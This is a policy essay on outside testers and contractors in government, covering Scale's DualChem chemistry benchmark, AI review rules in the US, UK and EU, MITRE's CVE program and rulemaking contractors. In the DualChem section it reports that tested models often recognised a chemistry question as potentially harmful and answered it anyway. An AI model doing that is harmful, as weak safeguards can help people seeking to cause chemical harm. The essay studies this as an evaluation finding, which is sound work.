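Testing an AI model for a dangerous ability involves choosing the danger, writing the tasks, setting the score that counts as worrying, running the test and reporting the result. Under US rules on government work, outsiders may write tasks, run models and draft reports, but officials must decide what to do about a dangerous model. It is less clear whether outsiders may set the worrying score. They may propose one, but if an agency will restrict every model that scores above it, choosing the score comes close to setting policy.

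Even when an official sets the score at which an agency starts to worry about a model, the tester can in effect make the decision by choosing the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose the agency worries about any model that answers more than 60% of the questions correctly, and a model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 40% of the hard ones. The model scores 65% if half of the questions are easy, but the same model scores 57%, below the threshold, if a third are easy.

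*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes limiting this problem by having each test of a dangerous ability specify the harm and the threshold, who the attacker is, what that attacker can already do, which obstacle the model removes, and how much faster, easier or more reliable the attack becomes. The test should measure the risk the model adds beyond that of the tools the attacker already has. A model that recites a textbook may score well without adding risk, because the attacker could have bought the textbook.

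### DualChem, a test of help with chemistry

DualChem is the first test to come out of Scale's agreement with CAISI. Scale published the results on 28 October 2026, twenty months after they signed. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the campaign.

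Scale proposed the partnership. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the idea grew out of the company's contact with the institute soon after it opened. Scale knew how to build tests, and the government understood the dangers and could bring people together. Scale then asked which areas of national security to start with, and officials chose chemistry. The original announcement had mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, so officials appear to have moved the work towards a more dangerous field.

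Under the terms Scale AI described in 2025, a developer of any size could have Scale test its model and then decide whether to share the results with the government. The institute would use the data it received to inform standards and policy. Letting developers choose makes testing easy for them to accept, but it also allows them to keep alarming results private.

The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but not money, so Scale presumably paid its own chemists. A company that the government doesn't pay has no need to please an official to get its next invoice approved, but it has to recover its costs elsewhere. Being the government's first outside tester is good advertising for Scale, which sells tests.

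DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), officials and government specialists advised on the scope and the types of question. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked each one. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, wanted questions that either an honest student or a poisoner might ask, because earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. She gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesise a protein, which could produce a useful or a harmful material.

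Scale ran more than 30 advanced models on the questions. The models averaged about 50% correct, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, chance alone could move a score of 67% by nearly four percentage points either way, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. An official could describe that result in at least three ways:

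| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in score | 48 − 32 | 16 percentage points |
| Relative gain in correct answers | 16 ÷ 32 | 50% more |
| Reduction in wrong answers | 16 ÷ 68 | 24% fewer |

All three are correct, but a summary that gave only the second would sound twice as alarming as one that gave only the third. This is one reason whoever reports a result has some influence over the decision, even after everyone has agreed on the method.

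### What the scores support

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis 2026) recommends reading AI safety tests as a scientist reads an experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The DualChem testers measured correct answers to chemistry questions. An attacker would also have to obtain ingredients, avoid poisoning himself and escape notice, and a question-and-answer test can't measure how much a model helps with those tasks. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but the people in the experiment were not beginners. Someone with a chemistry degree knows enough to ask good questions and reject some bad answers. A novice might gain more from a model because he has more to learn, or less because he can't use what it produces.

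The assisted group's 48% is also slightly below the average score of models working alone. If the participants had a typical model, they probably added little to its answers, and if they had one of the best, they made its answers worse. Either way, the help seems to have come more from the chemistry in the model's answers than from the participants' skill in using it.

Scale's most striking finding is that the models often identified a question as potentially harmful and then answered it anyway. Answering isn't in itself a failure, because every question also had an honest use, and a model that refused them all would be useless to a chemistry student. But a model with good safeguards would refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Sehwag's team looked for this pattern and did not find it. The models' ratings of each question's danger also agreed only weakly with the experts'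 ratings. These two results are better evidence of a fault in the safeguards than the refusal rate is. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough protection.

The scores will go out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in comparable biology tests no longer tell analysts anything, with recent gains concentrated in the difficult tasks. The RAND team used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability. In a common version of the theory, if a model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly, then:

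*information from the question ∝ p × (1 − p)*

A question is most informative when a model has an even chance of getting it right. One that it gets right 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information. DualChem's difficulty suited the models of 2026, which averaged close to 50%. If their successors score 95%, officials will need someone to write harder questions.

### How officials are meant to use it

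Fenkell described DualChem to FedScoop as another tool for assessing risk, and said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale's announcement sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous. That leaves the most political step to officials, in keeping with the law, but a score of 67% has no consequences until an agency decides what it means.

Sehwag suggests that tests like this could help procurement teams as well as policymakers. One route is through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs an AI platform for federal employees and partners with CAISI to improve how agencies test AI systems before using them. A poor result on safeguards could in principle keep a model off a government purchasing list. No agency appears to have linked a purchase, a restriction or a standard to DualChem, though it had been public for less than six weeks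 by early December.

### A tester whose customers are AI developers

Scale's main business is supplying AI developers with training data, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The company had also won a one-year Defense Department contract to develop ways of testing the department's language models. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with the institute, Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale for $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board.

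Gryphon Scientific had a similar conflict when it briefed the White House on models made by its clients, but it did not sell developers training data. Scale does, and its data teams could produce training examples that resemble its test questions, which would make a customer's model look more capable or better behaved than it was. Nobody has shown that Scale did this, but it would be hard for an outsider to detect because Scale keeps the questions secret.

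The secrecy is meant to keep dangerous answers from attackers and also to keep the scores meaningful, because, as Fenkell pointed out, models learn tests that are widely distributed. But critics cannot check DualChem's questions, just as they could not check most of Gryphon's AI tests.

Scale gave its fullest answer on independence in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). It said that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, that Wang would stay out of daily management, and that directors would withdraw from matters in which they had a conflict. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access". These promises were meant for customers worried about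 their trade secrets and do not cover whether Scale would report a bad result for a company that owned almost half of it.

Perrigo (2025) reported in *How Meta's $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* that some of Meta's rivals were unconvinced and took their business to other data companies. Their departure left Scale with fewer other developers to please but made Meta more important to it.

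CAISI does not seem to have publicly explained how it handles the conflict. Chris Fall, then its director, told Axios in May 2026 that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI, but he was talking about the centre's own agreements with developers. Federal contracting rules on organizational conflicts of interest do not settle the matter, because a CRADA is legally not a procurement contract.

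Officials chose the subject and advised on the types of question, which are the points where bias would do most harm. It seems reasonable for a company like Scale to write such a test, since it has the staff and the method, and a tester with no experience of developers' models might write a worse one. It is less reasonable for Scale to be the only body that runs it. If CAISI's employees have a copy of the questions and can repeat the test on models from Meta and its competitors, they can catch both favouritism and honest mistakes.

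Software may eventually make such checks easier. According to NIST's *Announcement*, CAISI has a second CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source tools for computing across organisations that do not want to share their data. With such tools, a tester could in principle run questions on a model without seeing the model or revealing the questions.

Like Gryphon, Scale has a commercial reason to find that more testing is necessary. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about. Scale AI (2025) announced a collaboration with Korea's AI Safety Institute a year before DualChem came out. Scale had hoped from the start that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. That would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in one company's questions could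 then mislead several governments at once.

### The June 2026 order and the agencies that review models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the review of powerful new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the review system within 60 days. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only had to be consulted. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026), the May draft did not include even that role.

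The agencies had to develop secret tests for one ability, cyber attack, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above it. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The work is divided differently from DualChem's at nearly every step.

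| Step | DualChem | Cyber review under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the danger | Officials, after Scale asked | The president |
| Writing the tasks | Scale's chemists, with advice from officials | The three lead agencies, in secret |
| Setting the worrying score | Nobody so far | The agencies, with the NSA's director deciding on models |
| Running the test | Scale | The government, on models that developers submit |
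| Reporting | Scale, in public | The agencies, to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The order gives outside testers no formal part in these reviews. It does not forbid the agencies to hire them, and the NSA uses many contractors, but a tester would need a security clearance to see the tasks. Other parts of the order give outsiders a somewhat larger role. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws, and the White House budget office was to look for existing grant money for people developing AI that detects them. The "trusted partners" receive a model early so that they can strengthen their own and others' defences, though they will presumably learn a good deal about the model too. Chemistry tests have no part in the review, because only cyber abilities count towards the threshold.

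The time limit also matters to outsiders. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. PBS noted that 30 days was shorter than some in the industry had expected. At the release rate R&D World reported, 90 days would be nearly twice the usual gap between a developer's models, and 30 days is about three fifths of it.

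An agency with 30 days to review a model can easily ask it 600 prepared questions, but would struggle to recruit chemists, write new questions and run an experiment with human volunteers. Short reviews therefore favour tests built beforehand, and outsiders might find more work preparing such tests than examining any particular model.

AI developers helped to shape the review. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites Politico's report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the voluntary framework and sent edits in late July. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. A White House official said that many more companies had taken part. Consulting the developers was sensible, because a voluntary system cannot work without their participation, but independent testers are not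 known to have had the same chance to influence how the government would test the developers' models.

The government also restricted AI models by means other than the review. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Officials separately asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in a letter which standards it used to judge a model a security risk, and which agencies decided. Until the administration answers, outsiders can't tell whether testing by CAISI or anyone else contributed to the directive, the government's strongest known action against an AI model.

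### Four days, three months and an acting director

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly CAISI's director for four days in spring 2026 before the administration pushed him out. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than three weeks, became acting head.

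If Fall's post was temporary from the beginning, his resignation is weak evidence of the administration's opinion of the centre. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had also spent three years at MITRE, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Stronger evidence came in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent head, that it had stopped publishing its research and that its employees were reporting to the White House.

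Scale's agreement survived all of this and two changes of the centre's name. This is some evidence for the argument that outsiders can provide continuity when officials change, but it is limited. Scale also lost its founder and gained a powerful shareholder in the same period, and the government scientists who advised on DualChem may have stayed throughout.

Because CAISI was no longer publishing, the public learned about DualChem from Scale, the company that built it, in a post that ends by inviting readers to talk to its sales staff. A director with authority and time might have published the government's own interpretation of the results, including any disagreement with Scale. An agency without such a director is also poorly placed to decide which score should cause concern.

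### Britain's institute and its grants

Britain's AI Security Institute does much more of its testing with its own employees. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. They wrote software for running tests, called Inspect, and made it free for companies and other governments to use. Staff who can build tests can also recognize when a contractor's tests are bad, so the institute is in a better position to overrule the contractor.

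The institute relied more on outsiders at first. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had hardly any AI researchers when it started in the summer of 2023, so it brought in specialist organisations, including Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, a London consultancy that also builds AI systems for companies and government departments. British officials therefore accepted conflicts of interest like those of Gryphon and Scale in the United States, but they recruited staff in the meantime.

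Most of the institute's publicly advertised money for outsiders now goes to research grants.

| Programme | Size | Individual grants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | About £4 million in the first round | Up to £200,000 | How AI could disrupt society and its essential systems |
| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million | Up to £200,000 | Unsolved problems in AI safety and security |
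| Alignment Project (2025) | £15 million at launch, about £27 million by early 2026 | £50,000 to £1 million | Keeping AI systems to their developers' and users' intentions |

A grant gives a researcher more freedom than a testing contract does. The institute describes the problems it wants solved and chooses which proposals to fund, about 60 in the Alignment Project's first round, but the researchers propose the methods and publish the findings. But grants are less likely to affect a particular decision, because an official who has to assess a model next month cannot wait for a university project to finish.

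Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from AI companies. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported it from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. All four have an interest in what the institute says about AI models. The institute chooses the projects, which gives some protection against the companies' influence, and the research should be useful whoever pays for it. Still, a public body needs to keep its testing of a company's models well separated from any grant programme the company contributes to.

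The institute can't order a developer to do anything. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Britain put no restriction on the model. British tests have most clearly affected developers' own decisions. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it had strengthened its safeguards after the institute's staff reported weaknesses in them. Those testers were public employees, and there is no comparable public example for the institute's contractors or grant holders.

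### The European AI Office's tender

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that CAISI and the British institute lack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, evaluate it, require its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

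In summer 2025 the office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with this work, divided into six lots. Five covered specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation of people; and wider risks to society. For each danger, the contractor would model how the harm could happen, develop tests, and keep the office informed as the risk changed. The sixth lot was for software to test AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The lots average about €1.5 million each, so a team could employ a handful of specialists for a few years. FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit, reportedly leads the group that won the weapons lot.

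Contractors on this tender have more influence over the early steps than Scale had with DualChem, because they help work out which routes to a disaster are plausible as well as writing the tests. The Commission still makes the final decision and must be able to defend it, since a developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A test that was good enough as advice might not hold up in court if a developer's lawyers challenged the tester's choice of questions and score.

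European law also addresses the conflict of interest that CAISI has left unexplained. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A company almost half owned by Meta would struggle to meet that condition. The rule applies to the experts who carry out these evaluations, while the contractors who build the tools come under the looser conflict-of-interest rules of ordinary EU procurement. The rule also makes qualified experts harder to find, because many of the people who know most about testing advanced models learned it by working for the companies that make them.

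Nothing public yet shows the Commission restricting a model or fining its developer on the strength of the contractors' tests.

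## MITRE's contract for the public list of software flaws, and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Scale AI's chemistry test affects a government decision only if an official chooses to use it. American agencies depend every day on another system that outsiders run, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number. The nonprofit MITRE launched the list in 1999, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security and unrelated to the AI centre CAISI, pays MITRE to run it.

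Attackers use software flaws to break into hospitals, pipelines and power companies, and a flaw in one common program can expose thousands of them at once. Each flaw on the list gets a standard number so that people trying to fix it know they are talking about the same one. CVE-2024-43573, for example, is a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2024. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared the list to the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

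### Influence through the numbering rules

Organisations other than MITRE number most flaws. By September 2025 more than 460 organisations, including software companies, national cyber response teams and research firms, had authority to issue numbers. All must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 25 August.

Under these rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which broadly means stealing data, altering it or making it inaccessible. An unsafe default setting normally counts, but an unsafe setting that a user chose despite clear documentation normally does not. The theft of a computer does not count, and simply overwhelming a website with traffic usually doesn't either. An organisation that still can't decide after an honest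 effort should issue a number.

The rules also affect how many flaws appear to exist. If 40 products contain the same faulty piece of code, they share one number. If 40 companies each wrote their own code and made the same mistake, they should get 40 numbers. A chart of recorded flaws would show forty times as many in the second case, though the danger to users might be identical.

The organisation whose approved area of responsibility best fits a flaw gets the first chance to number it, and this is often the company that made the product. Companies therefore often have the first say on whether their own products are flawed, which is a conflict of interest because flaws are bad publicity. The rules limit this conflict with deadlines. Once a flaw is public, the company has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or stays silent, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is real and, if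 so, has another body number it within a further 72 hours. A company can delay a valid number by about six days if everyone else keeps to the rules. People who find a flaw that is still secret have less protection, because they must go through a dispute procedure if the company denies that the flaw exists.

MITRE has three roles in this system. As secretariat, it gives final approval to each organisation's area of responsibility. It also supervises other organisations. As a last resort, it issues numbers itself, taking requests directly from people who have found a flaw when the supplier is unwilling to act or cannot be reached.

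A 24-member board approves rule changes and can revoke an organisation's authority to issue numbers. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) nevertheless describes the board as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final operational decisions. The security company runZero says CISA has three of the seats and cannot appoint anyone, but thinks the agency still has outsized influence because it pays for everything.

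Government decisions depend on these rules. In 2021 CISA began ordering civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and a flaw needed a CVE number before CISA would add it to the order's list. Officials kept the decision that the law reserves for them because they chose which flaws to add, but they chose from flaws that MITRE's system had already accepted.

A numbering rule applies whenever someone records a flaw, whereas a think tank's memo has an effect only if an official reads it and agrees. Officials may never hear about the flaws the rule leaves out. In August 2026, CISA acknowledged in guidance to agencies that the list is not comprehensive, because the rules exclude some kinds of flaw.

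### How the contract nearly lapsed

On Tuesday 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. He expected a break in service to cause "deterioration of national vulnerability databases and advisories" and to harm critical infrastructure. The letter apparently leaked. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but list no new flaws after 16 April. Matt Tait, an executive at the security firm Corellium, predicted that companies would struggle to tell which updates were urgent and so would leave dangerous software in use for longer.

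CISA at first confirmed that the contract would lapse, in a statement to ITPro quoted by the security company ThreatDown. Late that night, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension ran for eleven months, until 16 March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* put the contract's value at $57.8 million.

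The two organisations explained the episode differently. CISA later said there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem that it had solved in time. But Barsoum told The Record on the Wednesday that CISA had "identified incremental funding", and Pete Allor, a board member, later told CSO Online that the program used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget. An unsigned option is an administrative problem, so CISA's account may be true, but money was probably part of the reason nobody had signed.

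It is less clear whether the public outcry saved the program. People close to it told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had also been in doubt until the last minute on earlier occasions, so officials might have signed anyway. CISA's statement that the contract would lapse makes that less likely. In any case, MITRE had leverage that a consultant writing a report does not, because security teams around the world would have noticed within days if new numbers had stopped appearing. Many complained within hours of the letter.

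When the board met that Wednesday afternoon, a CISA representative assured it that support for the program extended "straight up to the top" of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the minutes (CVE Board (2025)). Any such support had not been enough to get the option signed earlier.

### Proposals for another home

That morning, a group of board members had announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would take over the list. They had spent a year planning it because they thought a resource used worldwide should not depend on one government. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that other organisations were also preparing to replace the system.

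The European Union's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own system for identifying flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposed a successor funded by several governments, with a more inclusive governing body. It also pointed out that the European database is built on CVE numbers and so gives Europe only limited independence from MITRE.

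In September 2025 CISA argued against moving the program elsewhere, partly on the grounds that private owners would put shareholders ahead of national security. The CVE Foundation has no shareholders, but it would need donors, and the software companies best able to donate are the ones whose flaws the list records.

### A secret contract and a surge in flaws

CISA and MITRE agreed on a new contract before the old option ran out. In January 2026 the CVE Board heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then (CVE Board, 2026). Sources told CSO Online that the program now appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget, and the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans.

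The contract's terms are secret. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a freedom of information request was still unanswered in March. A person close to the program called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The program looks safer than it did in April 2025, but the public can't tell how long the contract lasts or how CISA will judge MITRE's performance.

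*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would write CISA's role in the program into law and create a 15-member board. According to runZero, the amendment would give CISA real authority over who joins the board and require it to write a ten-year modernisation plan with NIST. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials were wary of rules that might stop the program from adapting. Board members had expressed similar discomfort in January about an earlier draft from a congressional committee.

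Meanwhile, the number of recorded flaws rose quickly. More than 67,000 new ones had appeared in 2026 by the middle of September, or about 8,000 a month, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. A forecast cited by O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, put the year's total at 96,000. The growth began well before 2026: Starks also reported that submissions to NIST's National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. AI models that help researchers find flaws faster are now adding to it.

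The program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number flaws that their AI models discover in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This should relieve other organisations of some work, but a developer that wants to show how capable its models are has a reason to be generous about what it counts as a flaw. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of flaws, described the arrangement as a pilot.

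More records do not necessarily help defenders. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, told Starks that a growing share of new records do not identify the affected product in machine-readable form, so someone has to match the flaw to the product by hand. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the records, but Alrich thought it would do nothing about this problem.

### What was cut elsewhere

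The administration reduced other outside work, and its own staff, much more severely. The table compares MITRE's CVE team with other groups.

| Group | What happened | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's CVE team | The contract came within about a day of lapsing in April 2025 | It continued without a break |
| Other MITRE staff in Virginia | MITRE announced 442 layoffs that month, after officials cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts | The cancelled projects ended |
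| Pentagon consultants | The defense secretary ended $5.1 billion of contracts in April 2025 | He expected the department's own employees to do it |
| Office of Net Assessment | The defense secretary closed it in March 2025 | He ordered a plan to rebuild it around new priorities |
| CISA's permanent staff | Numbers fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,540 by the end of May | CISA stopped much of its help with election security |
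| White House biodefence staff | The pandemic office lost nearly all its staff, and the senior biosecurity adviser resigned in July 2025 | A policy on pathogen research came more than ten months late |

The consulting cuts began in February 2025, when the General Services Administration asked agencies to justify their contracts with ten large firms. It expected those firms to receive more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. That figure is the value of the work under review and does not show how much the government eventually saved. Officials were most sceptical of contracts that produced only a report, research or coaching, as much of the outside work on catastrophic risk does. Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the ten firms, announced in May that it would cut about 2,500 jobs, or 7% of its workforce.

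In his April memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's employees could do the consultants' work more efficiently. But the department was also planning to cut its civilian workforce by 5% to 8%, so some of the work may have moved to an office that had just lost the people who could do it.

The Office of Net Assessment had studied long-term military competition since 1973, and Andrew Marshall, its first director, led it for 42 years. The office spent much of its small budget on studies by outsiders. When Hegseth closed it, he reassigned its civilian employees and ended its contracts. The employees kept government jobs but lost the positions that had given them influence. A rebuilt office could commission similar studies, but it would need time to recover the judgment and contacts of the people who left.

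### Whether contractors are easier to remove

Contractors are generally easier to dismiss under the law than established civil servants. An agency can end most contracts whenever it decides that doing so serves the government, or let them expire by not using an option to extend them. It normally needs evidence to dismiss an established employee for poor work, and must give the person notice and a chance to appeal.

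Those protections do not stop an agency from abolishing an office or offering people money to resign. They are also much weaker for employees in their first year or two. CISA fired about 130 such employees in February 2025. After a court order the next month, it reinstated them but put them on paid leave.

Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, said that about 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. Most of those who left had retired or accepted offers to resign. Losses on this scale show that permanent federal jobs were much less secure in 2025 than the word "permanent" implies. Nobody has published an equivalent count for contractors, so it is unclear which group lost the larger share.

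MITRE's experience suggests that work was more likely to survive if many people would miss it right away. MITRE kept the CVE contract in the same month that it announced 442 layoffs, so being a contractor, or even being MITRE, can't explain what survived. Companies and governments around the world used the list every day and had no replacement ready. When a study is cancelled, the office that reads it may be the only one to miss it, and perhaps not for months. This is only one case, however, and an administration willing to accept the disruption could still have let the contract lapse.

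The White House posts were never as secure as ordinary civil service jobs, because many were held by political appointees or staff on loan from agencies. A 2022 law created the pandemic office but did not require the president to keep it fully staffed. Disagreement about the new policy on pathogen research may have caused some of its delay, but fewer people were available to resolve the disagreement.

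Staff losses at CISA also weakened the government's control of MITRE. By March 2026 the agency had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director, and in September an acting official still led its cybersecurity division. Cerkovnik then announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). CAISI had similar turnover at the top, and program managers at IARPA and DARPA routinely leave because their terms are fixed. CISA's remaining staff have to supervise a contractor that has run the list since 1999 and knows far more about it than a new official would. They can still refuse to renew the contract, but would find it hard to judge whether anyone else could do the job.

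## What surveys and experiments show about outsiders' influence on officials

Well-known cases tend to make outsiders look more effective than they usually are, because few people write about briefings that officials soon forget. Historians study RAND's work on nuclear locks because a president eventually ordered the locks, and MITRE's contract became news because it nearly lapsed. Some researchers have avoided this bias by studying whole groups of regulations, contracts or proposals, including those that led nowhere. Most of them have studied routine government business, such as environmental rules and tax letters.

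### Contractors who help to write regulations

A federal regulation, or rule, has the same force as a law passed by Congress. An agency usually gathers data, publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and publishes the final version. Bridget Dooling of George Washington University and Rachel Augustine Potter of the University of Virginia studied what contractors do during this process. They did the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedures.

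*Final Report on Contractors in Rulemaking* (Dooling and Potter, 2022) draws on interviews with six contractors, 12 people who oversee agencies or study contracting, and 27 officials who write rules at six agencies, as well as a survey of agencies about contractors' part in particular recent rules. Dooling and Potter found their 45 interviewees partly by asking each person to suggest others, which can produce a group of people who know one another and think alike. The study can therefore show that a practice exists but not how common it is, so they did not estimate how many agencies use contractors to write rules.

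The officials disagreed sharply about contractors' role in rulemaking. One said of contractors that "they're feds—but in italics". Another thought any contractor involvement would be "highly irregular" and could not remember any that went beyond clerical help. Dooling and Potter found that contractors were essential to rulemaking at some agencies and had no part in it at others, so both officials may have described their own agencies accurately.

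In *Rulemaking by Contract* (2022), Dooling and Potter concluded that contractors take part in almost every stage of rulemaking. Contractors sorted public comments, ran meetings with interested groups, estimated the costs and benefits of a proposal, and wrote first drafts of regulations. Even simple tasks such as sorting comments can matter. If 40 engineers warn about the same fault in a proposed safety test, and a contractor files their letters among 5,000 complaints about cost, the official may never hear of the fault.

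*Regulatory Body Shops* (Dooling and Potter 2024) divides these contractors into three types. The table below is a plainer version of their comparison, which Christopher Walker reproduces in a review for the online law journal Jotwell.

| | Clerical help | Specialist input | Contractors who work like staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Administrative | Substantive | Substantive, sometimes administrative too |
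| Number of tasks | Any | One or a few | Many |
| Relationship with the agency | Any | Short | Long, and inside the agency |
| Visibility within the agency | Medium | High | Low |
| Visibility to the public | Low | High | Low |

Gryphon Scientific's pathogen study fits the description of specialist input, since everyone involved knew who wrote it and critics could attack it in public. The support contractors at IARPA and DARPA are more like staff, although they help run research programs rather than write rules.

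Contractors who work like staff can influence a rule through many small choices that nobody examines. Suppose a contractor makes 40 small choices while drafting a rule, and the supervising official has a 5% chance of overlooking each. On average, two choices will go into the rule unexamined, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Most of the unexamined choices will be harmless, but the official can't know which ones.

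### What agencies spend on this help

In Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?*, Potter added up the contracts that agencies recorded under two spending codes. From fiscal year 2001 to 2021, agencies spent an average of $26 million a year under the code for regulatory studies and $13 million under the code for cost-benefit studies. Spending peaked at $64 million in 2017. The government spent about $400 billion on all service contracts in 2020, roughly 10,000 times the combined yearly average for the two codes.

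| Agency | Spending, 2001–2021 | Spending, 2020 | Significant final rules, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $380.5 million | $20.4 million | 20 |
| Defense | $121.5 million | $5.7 million | 6 |
| Health and Human Services | $92.4 million | $19.6 million | 34 |
| Homeland Security | $73.6 million | $5.7 million | 12 |
| Transportation | $54.9 million | $0.4 million | 13 |

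Homeland Security and Transportation issued almost the same number of significant rules in 2020, but Homeland Security recorded more than 14 times as much spending. Transportation may have done more of the work with its own employees or recorded its contracts under other codes.

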